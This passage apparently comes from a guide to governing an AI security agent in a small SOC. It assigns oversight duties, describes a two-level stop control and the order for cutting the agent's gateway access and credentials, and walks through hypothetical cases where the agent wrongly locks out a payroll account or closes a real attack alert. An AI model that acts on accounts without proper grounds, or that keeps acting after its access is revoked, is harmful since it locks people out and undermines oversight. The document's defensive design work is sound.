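| Restart the agent | SOC manager and head of the identity team together | Confirm that someone has found and fixed the cause |
| Report an incident | Head of compliance, advised by the data protection officer | Notify regulators without needing the SOC manager's consent |
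| Deal with suppliers | Contract manager | Reach the right person at each vendor during an incident |

A ten-person SOC may not have enough people to give each duty to a different person, so one person can hold several. The lead engineer shouldn't also control the agent's credentials or choose the cases for review, because those duties check the engineer's work. The SOC manager shouldn't decide alone whether to report an incident, since the report may describe the failure of an agent that the manager championed.

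Stopping the agent should be easier than restarting it. A needless stop makes some extra work for the analysts, while a delayed one could let the agent lock out dozens of people. Stopping the agent during a real attack is dangerous because that is when the team most needs help, so the control should have at least two settings. One would block the agent's actions but let it keep reading and reporting. The other would shut it down completely and send every alert to people.

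The analyst should block the agent at the gateway first, and the identity team should then revoke its credentials. In the reverse order, an agent whose access tokens last ten minutes may be able to keep acting for up to ten minutes after the identity team stops issuing new ones. A drill every few months would show whether these steps work at night and whether any old keys are still active.

Suppose the agent wrongly disables the payroll employee's account at 9:47. The analyst on shift blocks the agent's actions and restores the account, and the finance department checks the payroll run. The lead engineer then uses the trace to find the cause. If an analyst approved the lockout, the independent reviewer checks what the approval screen showed before anyone discusses the analyst's performance.

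If internal audit discovers that the agent closed an alert about a real attack 17 days ago, the SOC manager starts the incident response and has people recheck similar closures. The head of compliance records when the agent received the evidence and when the reviewer recognized the attack, then works out which deadlines apply. The executive who accepted the risk suspends the agent's permission to close alerts until someone can explain the mistake.
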